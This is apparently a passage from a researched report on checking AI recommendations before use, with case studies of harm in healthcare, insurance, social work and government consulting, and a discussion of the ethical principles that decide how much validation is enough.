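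The supporters' reply justifies using models to decide what to test, and to inform a decision that can't wait for a test. It is less persuasive for the hard-to-reach groups that researchers are so tempted to simulate, because those are the groups with the fewest human answers to check a simulation against. Publishing simulated results as findings would also create a new problem. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted by taz, fears a degenerative process in which synthetic results are used to produce the next generation of synthetic data.

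### AI and expert advice on homelessness

Recommending a policy requires forecasting its probable effects and judging which matter most. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared language models' recommendations on homelessness with those of experts. They prepared 40 scenarios for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) and 10 that named no city. Each scenario described a dilemma for a non-profit organisation and offered four policies.

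The experts were scholars, two each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, who worked on homelessness either in non-profits or closely with them. Each ranked the four policies in 10 scenarios from their own city and the 10 general ones. The researchers told them there was no single correct answer.

Le Coz and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often two advisers had the same first choice, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. They also compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four policies make six pairs, so two advisers who put four pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order have a tau of 0.33. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on the local scenarios. The "highest possible" column depends on how much the experts disagreed, because no adviser can agree with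 both of two experts who chose different policies.

| City | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and experts | Same first choice: the two experts | Highest possible match with both experts | Tau: GPT-4.1 and experts | Tau: the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 75% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

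GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on first choices at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. This was a low standard in South Bend, where the experts agreed on only two of ten scenarios. In Johannesburg, the experts' full rankings were much closer to each other than to the model's. All these figures are imprecise, because a single changed answer would move the experts' agreement by ten percentage points.

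The experts agreed even less on the general scenarios, with the same first choice in 33% of comparisons and a tau of 0.07. GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert on six of these ten scenarios, the Barcelona expert on four and the Johannesburg expert on two. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that this might reflect the amount of American writing in its training data. Asking four other models to consider the local context brought their choices closer to those of the main Johannesburg expert.

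#### Where the advice diverged

The kinds of policy each side preferred are more informative than the agreement rates. The researchers had tagged every option using the capability approach, a way of judging policies by what they enable people to do and be. The experts often chose policies that gave homeless people more control over their lives or stronger ties to others, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their cars, it chose a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants for converting buildings into permanent rooms. Scattered differences of opinion could also have produced a 50% agreement rate, so researchers need to look for a consistent pattern like this one.

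Asking several models would not necessarily correct it. Apart from one small model, the models chose the same policy as each other 70% to 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 also helped determine the range of options, because it wrote most of the scenarios, which the researchers and experts then reviewed. Le Coz and colleagues reply, correctly, that choosing among policies is a different task from writing them, but an expert still could not choose a policy that was missing from the list.

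The team also tried to judge the advice by its results in a computer simulation of homelessness in Barcelona. In three scenarios where GPT-4.1's recommendations differed from the expert's, GPT-4.1's policies met the simulated people's needs slightly better than the expert's did. But the simulation used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to set how each policy would change people's behaviour, so the result depends on that model's assumptions, which need checking for the same reasons as any simulated respondent's answers. The simulation also covered only two months, too short for job training or new housing to show much benefit.

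#### Comparing AI with past decisions and written recommendations

*Street-Level AI* (2025) tested models on a narrower task, deciding which homeless people should get help first. The models' rankings had little or even negative correlation with official vulnerability scores, and they predicted caseworkers' actual decisions poorly. Both results are reasons not to hand the task to a model, but neither standard is clearly right, because caseworkers can only give out what is available, and *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) notes that the scoring tool in Los Angeles was never designed to match people with resources.

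Researchers can also score AI advice against recommendations that people have already written. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) used AI models as graders and found that models gave better recommendations when subject experts designed the prompt. Two of the graders, based on GPT-4 and a Cohere model, gave higher scores to their own outputs, the same bias that Philipp and colleagues found in medicine. Even an impartial grader would mark down a good idea that the original report left out.

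### Who should judge a policy?

More evidence could settle some disagreements about policy. A trial might show whether a monitored car park reduces assaults, but not how a city should weigh fewer assaults this winter against more permanent rooms next year, or whether it should help the people in most danger or those most likely to leave the streets for good. Later events don't settle these questions either, because a city that builds the car park can't observe what the grants would have achieved.

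A single accuracy score for policy advice therefore hides a choice of values. Evaluators can check an AI's factual claims and forecasts against evidence, and separately report which goals its recommendations favour and how much the panel members disagree. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus first would hide the disagreement that the city's elected leaders have to resolve.

The panel can also include people who have been homeless. Scholars and non-profit staff know the research and the local services, but people who have slept in their cars know whether they would use a monitored car park, and the decision affects them directly. The National Alliance to End Homelessness, in *State and Local Policy Levers to Address Homelessness* (2025), asks policymakers to consider how they will involve people with "lived expertise" in developing and carrying out a policy. These people will also disagree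 with one another, and the few who join a panel may not speak for the rest, so evaluators can recruit several and report their rankings separately from the experts'.

Simulated respondents would fill those seats cheaply, but using them would be risky. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which models answered questions in the role of people from particular demographic groups. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected of a group more than what its members said. If the same holds for homelessness, a simulated panel would mostly reflect what housed people believe about homeless people.

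## What harm has followed when the check was missing or nominal?

Most of the errors described so far turned up in tests, before anyone acted on them. In the cases below, a hospital, an insurer, a government department or a patient had already acted on an AI's output. The evidence varies in strength, so this section uses three terms. "Established harm" means people lost something identifiable and someone has documented the AI's part in it. "Measured error" means researchers, auditors or users recorded wrong outputs but did not trace the effects on people. "Unproven allegation" means a disputed claim that no court or study has settled.

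| Case | How the check failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | No independent test before wide use | Measured error |
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot | No adequate test of the altered version | Measured error |
| American care-management algorithm | Wrong target | Established harm: patients missed out on extra care |
| IBM Watson for Oncology | Wrong target | Measured error, known from leaked documents |
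| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | In name only | Unproven allegation |
| AI note-taking in health and social work | In name only | Measured error, plus one privacy breach |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | In name only | Established harm, mainly financial |
| Bromide poisoning | No expert between advice and user | Established injury; the chatbot's role is probable |

### No independent check before use

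Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

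Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published such a test in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh objected to the definition rather than to Epic's analysis, because it was of little use to a hospital that wants to find the cases its doctors are missing.

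The alerts added little to what doctors were already doing. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, about a third. In all but 183 of those 843 cases, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway, so only about one alerted stay in 38 involved a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Later tests also found problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Much of the burden of false alarms fell on nurses. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. These findings do not show that the model killed anyone. The Michigan study compared alerts with treatment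 and did not measure whether patients fared worse than they would have without the model.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

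Despite the good AUC, staff would still face many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, they would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far too many alerts. The study was not designed to measure deaths. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original.

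Researchers originally designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, planned to rely on it after closing its human helpline in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reports that AI features added later led Tessa to give weight-loss advice. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it and published its replies. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* describes critics' examples of the advice, including counting calories and aiming for a deficit of up to 1,000 a day.

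The association took Tessa offline and acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful". Any earlier evidence about Tessa was about the researchers' version. A tester posing as someone with an eating disorder could have found the fault before the public did. Maxwell and a psychologist who repeated her test documented the bad advice, but neither was a user in need of help, and nobody has shown how many such users received or followed it.

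### A check against the wrong target

An AI can pass a careful test and still do harm if the test measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

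The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of its accuracy would have found little wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, but would have made up 46.5% if it had selected equally sick patients from both groups.

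This counts as established harm because real patients lost priority for a service they needed, although the researchers did not measure how much their health suffered. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. Choosing a target closer to the programme's purpose was enough to achieve this, without a more powerful algorithm or a stricter reviewer.

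IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a flawed reference standard. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it largely on cases they had made up, and its answers reflected their preferences more than the recorded results of treatment. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), by the STAT journalists Ross and Swetlitz, described a made-up case of a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson suggested a drug that carries a warning against use in patients who are bleeding severely. The hospital replied that this was part of system testing and involved no real patient, and the article identified no one injured by the advice.

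Because Watson was trained on one New York hospital's preferences, its agreement with that hospital's doctors shows only that it learned their habits, which might suit patients in Bangkok poorly if the drugs, prices or patients differ. Agreement with other doctors is better evidence. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) found 93% concordance with a panel of specialists in India over 638 cases. This shows that two groups of doctors would treat most patients alike, but not whether those patients would live longer than on another treatment.

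### A check in name only

#### Insurers' algorithms

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care they should need.

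The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of the doctors who were supposed to decide. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, reviewers were nominally free to disagree with the program but had a strong personal reason not to. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, by comparison, overruled their program in about a third of flagged cases.

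UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge left that question for later in the case and ordered the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, staff incentives and the company's internal AI Review Board. Her order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also cites a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind it. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or whether the program caused them.

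The case is far from a verdict. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence.

Even a verdict may not establish how many patients needed the care they were refused. Federal law overrode several of the original claims, and the surviving ones concern UnitedHealth's contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. One measure of damages in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the extra amount members paid for plans that lacked the promised review. The plaintiffs could win on that basis without a finding on medical need.

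Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. Patients are also suing Cigna over a different system, which allegedly let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second, too fast to read them.

#### Notes that nobody checks properly

AI transcription tools, often called scribes, turn conversations into draft official notes. Their errors matter because other people later act on those notes. A colleague may intervene after reading a false report that a client has talked of suicide, and a doctor who reads the wrong drug name may prescribe that drug.

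In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of these tools in social work. CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use the tools, which have put "gibberish" and false warnings of suicidal thoughts into people's records. Social workers also reported benefits, mainly time saved. In *Scribe and prejudice*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided someone reviews the output properly.

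The review looks like the weak part of the arrangement. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely over what a "human in the loop" means. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the study's description of current approaches to evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* points out that social workers may face professional or legal consequences for errors. An employer that has never measured how often its AI scribe makes errors can't tell them how closely they need to check its output.

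Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drugs and diagnoses in notes that AI scribes wrote for doctors. The NHS uses 27 AI scribe products, and the regulator treats none of them as a medical device.

Ontario's Auditor General tested such tools more systematically in 2026, by running 20 systems on simulated consultations. TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, a Polish news report, gives the results:

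- 45% of the systems added false information or suggested treatment, such as blood tests, that nobody had mentioned.
- 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 of the 20 left out important details about the patient's mental health.

Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* adds that the province's procurement agency had approved the vendors of these inaccurate systems. Officials responded that doctors have to review every note. But omissions are easy to overlook, and a doctor who checks each line against memory loses some of the time the scribe saved.

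The auditors also described a confirmed harm that proofreading would not have prevented. At one hospital, a note-taking system recorded doctors discussing a patient and sent the patient's private information to current and former staff.

HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use medical technology, as saying that no US federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. It also mentions a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most saved more than half an hour a day. The time saved is immediate and easy to measure, but a wrong drug in a record may do no harm until another doctor relies on it months later.

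#### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

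The false references and the refund are established. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood, and there is no evidence that a jobseeker lost money because of them. But readers use references to check claims, and neither the consultants nor the department caught the fakes before publication. If one in five references was invented, looking up ten at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one fake. False findings from AI-coded data are harder to catch, because every label refers to a real text.

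### No expert between the advice and the user

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of about 7. He told the doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital.

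The poisoning is beyond reasonable doubt, because the blood level, the symptoms and the patient's account all fit. The chatbot's role is less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation and could not tell what he had asked or whether he had ignored a warning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible but does not show what ChatGPT told him.

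Who was at fault could depend on how he worded his question. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the chatbot might have correctly answered a question about cleaning, and the man might have applied the answer to food on his own. He was also keen on dietary experiments and might have found the idea on a website without a chatbot. A single case can show that this kind of injury is possible, but not how many people have received similar advice or whether chatbots cause more poisonings than the search engines and forums they partly replace.

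A pharmacist would probably have asked what the bromide was for. No such person was involved, so the man had to catch the error himself, and he didn't know enough to recognise it.

### Why incident counts mislead

Reports of harm rarely state how many people could have been harmed in the same way. ChatGPT Health reportedly has 40 million daily users. If one in ten million of them received a disastrous answer, there would be four such answers a day, enough to fill a weekly newspaper column. Someone who read only the column could not tell that rate from one a hundred times higher.

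Tessa had about 2,500 users, according to Gizmodo, but outsiders could not find out how many of them had received the weight-loss advice. If 5% had, that would be 125 people, and nothing in the public record would be different.

Known cases understate the harm because reporting is poor. Ontario's health ministry says that about 5,000 doctors use AI scribes and that it has no reports of patient harm. But a doctor can report a harmful note only after noticing that it is wrong, and a doctor who notices will usually correct it before it hurts anyone. Most errors that do harm therefore go unnoticed, and their effects are easy to blame on something else, as when software misses a patient's sepsis and the death is attributed to the disease alone.

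Complaints can also overstate the rate of error. The "90% error rate" cited online for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials are untested, so the true share of wrong decisions could in principle be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% is too high an estimate for all denials, but 180 is too low a count of wrong ones because many people who were wrongly refused are too ill or tired to appeal. A reversal may also reflect new documents rather than a mistake in the original decision.

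Journalists then choose which cases the public hears about. A man who poisons himself on a chatbot's advice is more newsworthy than a follow-up test that nobody ordered, although omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. Press selection also affects the databases that researchers use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) as one of dozens of reports on Tessa, so anyone who counts reports instead of incidents will count Tessa dozens of times. Old cases can also recirculate as new ones. HEALTH CARE un-covered wrote about the UnitedHealth lawsuit, filed in 2023, because "BREAKING" posts about it were spreading again.

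To measure its error rate, an organisation has to look for errors instead of waiting for reports. A council could draw 500 AI-written notes at random and have someone compare them with the recordings. If five contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.3% to 2.3%. To learn about harm, the council would also have to find out what colleagues did after reading those five notes.

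## Which ethical principles decide how much checking is enough?

A council that finds serious errors in 1% of its AI-written notes still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The answer depends on how the errors affect people, how useful the notes are and who agreed to the risk, so sampling more notes won't settle it.

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for such questions. In 1979, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, in *The Belmont Report*, gave American researchers three principles for studies involving people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who worked on the Commission's staff, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress in the same year. They list four principles, because they separate avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) from doing good (beneficence), which the Commission had put under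 one heading. Each principle calls for a different kind of evidence about an AI system:

| Principle | What it asks | What a validation study should report |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Do not injure people | Errors weighted by severity, including omissions |
| Beneficence | Act for people's good | Whether people do better with the AI than with the comparator |
| Respect for persons | Let people make informed choices, and protect those who can't | Whether people know about the AI and its error rate, and have agreed to its use |
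| Justice | Share benefits and burdens fairly | Errors and benefits for each group as well as on average |

A system can satisfy one ethical principle and fail another. For example, a note-taking tool that makes no mistakes but saves no time avoids harm without providing any benefit.

An overall error rate can also hide an injustice to a smaller group. Suppose an AI makes serious errors for 2% of the 900 patients in one group and 12% of the 100 in another. The overall rate is 3%. A random test on 200 patients would include only about 20 from the smaller group, and would have a nearly 30% chance of finding at most one serious error among them. Researchers who want to know how well the AI works for that group have to deliberately recruit more of its members.

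Consent depends on the other evidence, because a patient can't weigh an error rate that nobody has measured. The Commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Voluntariness is a problem when the only alternative to the AI is no care. The Commission saw a similar difficulty with prisoners, who might volunteer for research only because of their living conditions.

### The argument for testing before use

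People who want compulsory testing often point to a bad outcome, but their case is easier to judge as an argument:

1. The recommendation can cause serious harm.
2. The person affected can't see its errors.
3. Testing would reveal enough of those errors to matter.
4. Therefore testing should come before use.

The World Health Organization comes close to this conclusion in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO puts the burden of proof on the companies that develop these models or build products from them, and says nobody should assume that a model is safe and effective, or better than existing methods. It also recommends that governments allow experimental use of unapproved clinical decision tools only in authorised trials or in "sandboxes",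 where regulators supervise a test in real clinics.

Whether a recommendation can cause serious harm depends more on how it is used than on the product. The same chatbot might explain what cholesterol is in one conversation and suggest a drug dose in the next. Treating both as dangerous would be hard to defend, but an exemption for "general information" would have covered the question about replacing chloride that may have led to a man's bromide poisoning. WHO recognises a grey zone between clinical and "wellness" products, and warns that a tool that seems low-risk may escape evaluation and still cause harm.

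The second premise is true of most patients, who often have no way to check a diagnosis. WHO notes that people may not know that a model contributed to their care, which makes it hard to seek compensation. But people can notice some errors. A patient who takes the same tablet every morning may notice the wrong drug name in her notes, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed many risk scores that were too low. When someone can realistically catch the errors, the test should cover the AI and that person together.

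The third premise is the weakest. Epic had tested its sepsis model against a poor definition of sepsis, and the best-known figure for ChatGPT Health came from only four vignettes. Both tests would have met a requirement to "validate". To support the conclusion, the premise has to refer to a good test, with a suitable reference standard and participants like the people who will use the system.

Testing an AI system before release can't find every problem, because some appear only in use. The Commission made the same point about medicine in general, writing that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful" and that this learning may itself expose people to risk. It therefore thought that doctors should formally study radically new procedures at an early stage. Applied to AI, this argument supports a slightly different conclusion from the one above. Before release, developers should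 do the tests that put nobody at risk, and the first real use should be a study, with consent, monitoring and a way to stop.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

The argument also leaves out the harm that testing causes by delaying a tool that works. A woman who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic might get good advice from an untested chatbot this evening. If a regulator makes her wait two years for a trial, she may come to harm that the chatbot would have prevented, and no incident database will record it. The Commission accepted the general point, arguing that beneficence requires concern both for the risks of research and for the benefits people lose when it doesn't go ahead.

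Moëll and Sand Aronsson raise a related objection in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025), arguing that a purely prohibitive approach would probably drive use of the models underground, away from oversight. They borrow harm reduction from drug policy, where needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to quit first. In medicine, they want patients and clinicians to verify a model's answers, and hospitals to set stricter rules for riskier uses.

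This argument is persuasive for chatbots that anyone can open on a phone. It is much weaker for a system that an insurer or a hospital installs, because the organisation can choose not to switch it on. Checking by users is also only a partial substitute for testing. People who have no doctor must do the most checking, and they are usually the least able to do it. But it would be absurd to stop them using a chatbot until someone had tested it against the best hospital in the country.

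### Which comparator is fair?

Suppose a chatbot advises people with new symptoms on whether to seek urgent care, and 40 of every 1,000 users make a dangerously wrong decision after consulting it. Without the chatbot, 150 of every 1,000 people decide wrongly in a remote district with no doctor, compared with 10 in a city where a nurse answers the phone within minutes.

| | Wrong decisions without the chatbot | Wrong decisions with it | Effect per 1,000 people |
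|---|---|---|---|
| Remote district | 150 | 40 | 110 fewer |
| City with a nurse line | 10 | 40 | 30 more |

The chatbot's error rate is 4% in both places. That is a good reason to offer it in the district but to keep the nurses in the city, because the fair comparison is with the help people in each place would otherwise get. A developer therefore can't use evidence of the chatbot's value in the district to sell it to the city.

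Somebody has to measure both figures, though. The 4% must come from people using the chatbot because, as Bean and colleagues found, a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well its users do. The 150 needs evidence too, because people without a doctor may still do well if they have a good pharmacist or an experienced neighbour.

"No care" may also be the result of a choice. If the health ministry could run a nurse line for the district at the same cost, and the line would reduce wrong decisions to 20, the chatbot's 40 looks much worse. WHO similarly warns that when governments buy AI, it may displace investments that are more effective, equitable and affordable.

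The same example shows how delay can cause harm. If 1,000 people in the district would use the chatbot each month, a six-month wait would lead to 660 wrong decisions that the chatbot would have prevented. But that calculation assumes the result that the test is supposed to establish. If the true figure with the chatbot were 200 wrong decisions per 1,000, six months of early use would add 300 wrong decisions. The ministry can reduce the harm done while it finds out by introducing the chatbot village by village, in random order, and comparing the villages that have it with those still waiting. Few programmes can reach every village at once anyway.

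Supervised release of this kind is hardest where people need it most. WHO suggests that sandboxes may be appropriate only in countries that formally regulate new health products and protect personal data, and it describes regulators in poorer countries as under-resourced and overwhelmed. The Commission recalled that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of research, while private patients got most of the benefits. Supervised release could lead to a similar injustice if a company learned from its mistakes in the district and then sold the improved version only in the city.

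### More evidence for graver effects

Proportionality means asking for more evidence when a wrong recommendation would do more damage, be harder to undo or affect more people. The Commission wanted review committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on the justification when research carried a significant risk of serious impairment. WHO describes a similar risk-based system, which would set a higher burden of proof for tools that write prescriptions, advise people with severe depression or are used by vulnerable people.

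More severe errors call for a larger test as well as a stricter one. If researchers check 300 randomly chosen, unrelated cases and find no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A clinic that can tolerate one unnecessary appointment in 100 therefore needs a much smaller study than a clinic testing for fatal overdoses, since even one overdose in 1,000 would presumably be too many.

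The number of people affected matters because a model repeats its mistakes. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a dose might treat 2,000 patients, and if the mistake matters for one in 1,000 of them, it will harm two. If 500 doctors with as many patients each use a model that makes the same mistake, it will harm 1,000. Colleagues who would have corrected the doctor may also be reading the model's answer, so they may not catch the mistake.

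Proportionality is hard to apply because people have to judge the risk before they have the evidence. A developer will be inclined to call its product low-risk and so avoid the test that would show otherwise. A safer rule is to classify a use by the worst plausible result of following a wrong answer, and to use the test to measure how likely a wrong answer is. WHO also holds that every AI system in healthcare must respect dignity, autonomy and privacy, however small the danger or large the benefit.

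### Should causing harm count for more than failing to prevent it?

The 40 people who decide wrongly with the chatbot may not all be among the 150 who would have decided wrongly without it. For example, the chatbot might correct 125 of those 150 but mislead 15 others who would have gone to hospital on their own. It would then prevent far more harm than it causes, but it would still harm those 15 people.

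The physiologist Claude Bernard, whom the Commission cites, held that we should not injure one person, however much others would benefit. On a strict reading, the harm to the 15 would be enough to rule out the chatbot. Beauchamp and Childress think duties not to harm are usually stricter than duties to help, but they don't rank one above the other in every case. It is reasonable to give errors of commission some extra weight because the 15 would otherwise have been all right, they didn't agree to be sacrificed for the others, and it is easier to say who is responsible for what happened to them.

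Others think the distinction doesn't matter morally in itself. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who, with the same intention, watches his cousin drown by accident. Rachels argued that if the second man is no better than the first, the bare difference between killing and letting die can't matter. His critics reply that the malice in both stories hides a difference that appears in ordinary cases. A patient might also point out that she asked for advice, so an adviser who leaves out the vital test fails in a duty that a passer-by doesn't have.

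The weight given to each kind of error can decide which system a hospital buys. Suppose that system A makes 2 severe errors of commission and 10 of omission per 1,000 cases, while system B makes 6 of commission and 3 of omission. If both kinds count equally, B is better, with 9 errors against 12. If an error of commission counts double, A is better, with 14 points against 15. The two systems tie when an error of commission counts 1.75 times as much as an error of omission.

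The NOHARM benchmark weights errors of commission and omission equally. Its results also show why weighting commission very heavily could make systems less safe. Across 176 models and combinations of models, Wu and colleagues found that safety was highest at intermediate levels of what they call restraint, the tendency to avoid recommendations of doubtful value.

The two kinds of error are also harder to separate in advice than in surgery. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday, a benchmark might record the failure to recommend an ambulance as an omission. But if he was about to go to hospital, the advice stopped him, which is much closer to causing the harm than if he would have stayed at home anyway. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, so that buyers can apply their own weights. Where there is a control group, evaluators should also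 count how many people ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI.

### What differs in social research

The Commission did not decide how its principles should apply to social experiments. It explained in a footnote that such experiments might raise substantially different problems from biomedical research, and it left those problems to a successor body.

One difference is that people harmed by a social study may never have taken part in it. If a model mistakes one party's rough jokes for hostility, a platform that relies on the finding may suspend more of that party's supporters, who never consented to the study and cannot trace their suspensions to it. When respondents are simulated, there are no participants for the usual consent rules to protect, but the study may still misrepresent a real group. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR)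 concluded that synthetic responses are the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, add that models probably simulate a group less accurately the more it costs to reach its members. The groups that researchers are most tempted to simulate would then bear most of the errors.

Social research also has no treating professional, such as a doctor who may notice that bad advice doesn't fit the patient in front of her. An official who reads that 62% of tenants support a new rule has only the number. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation that had admitted to inventing polls as a "short-term social experiment". By then, at least one news outlet, several online poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared the results, and answers made up by a model would mislead readers in much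 the same way.

Social researchers can retract a false finding, which is a reason to require less proof than in medicine. But a retraction doesn't undo a law based on that finding, so the standard of proof should be higher when a study is likely to influence a decision.

The profession has responded mainly with rules on labelling and disclosure. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June 2026, AI-generated responses are not "participants", and researchers should not call data created by AI a "poll" or a "survey". They must report the number of human responses, explain how they generated any artificial ones and acknowledge the limitations of their AI tools. If they find an error that could change how people interpret published results, they must correct it in a forum as similar as possible to the original. FiftyPlusOne, which averages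 election polls, goes further and excludes all synthetic data (*Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*).

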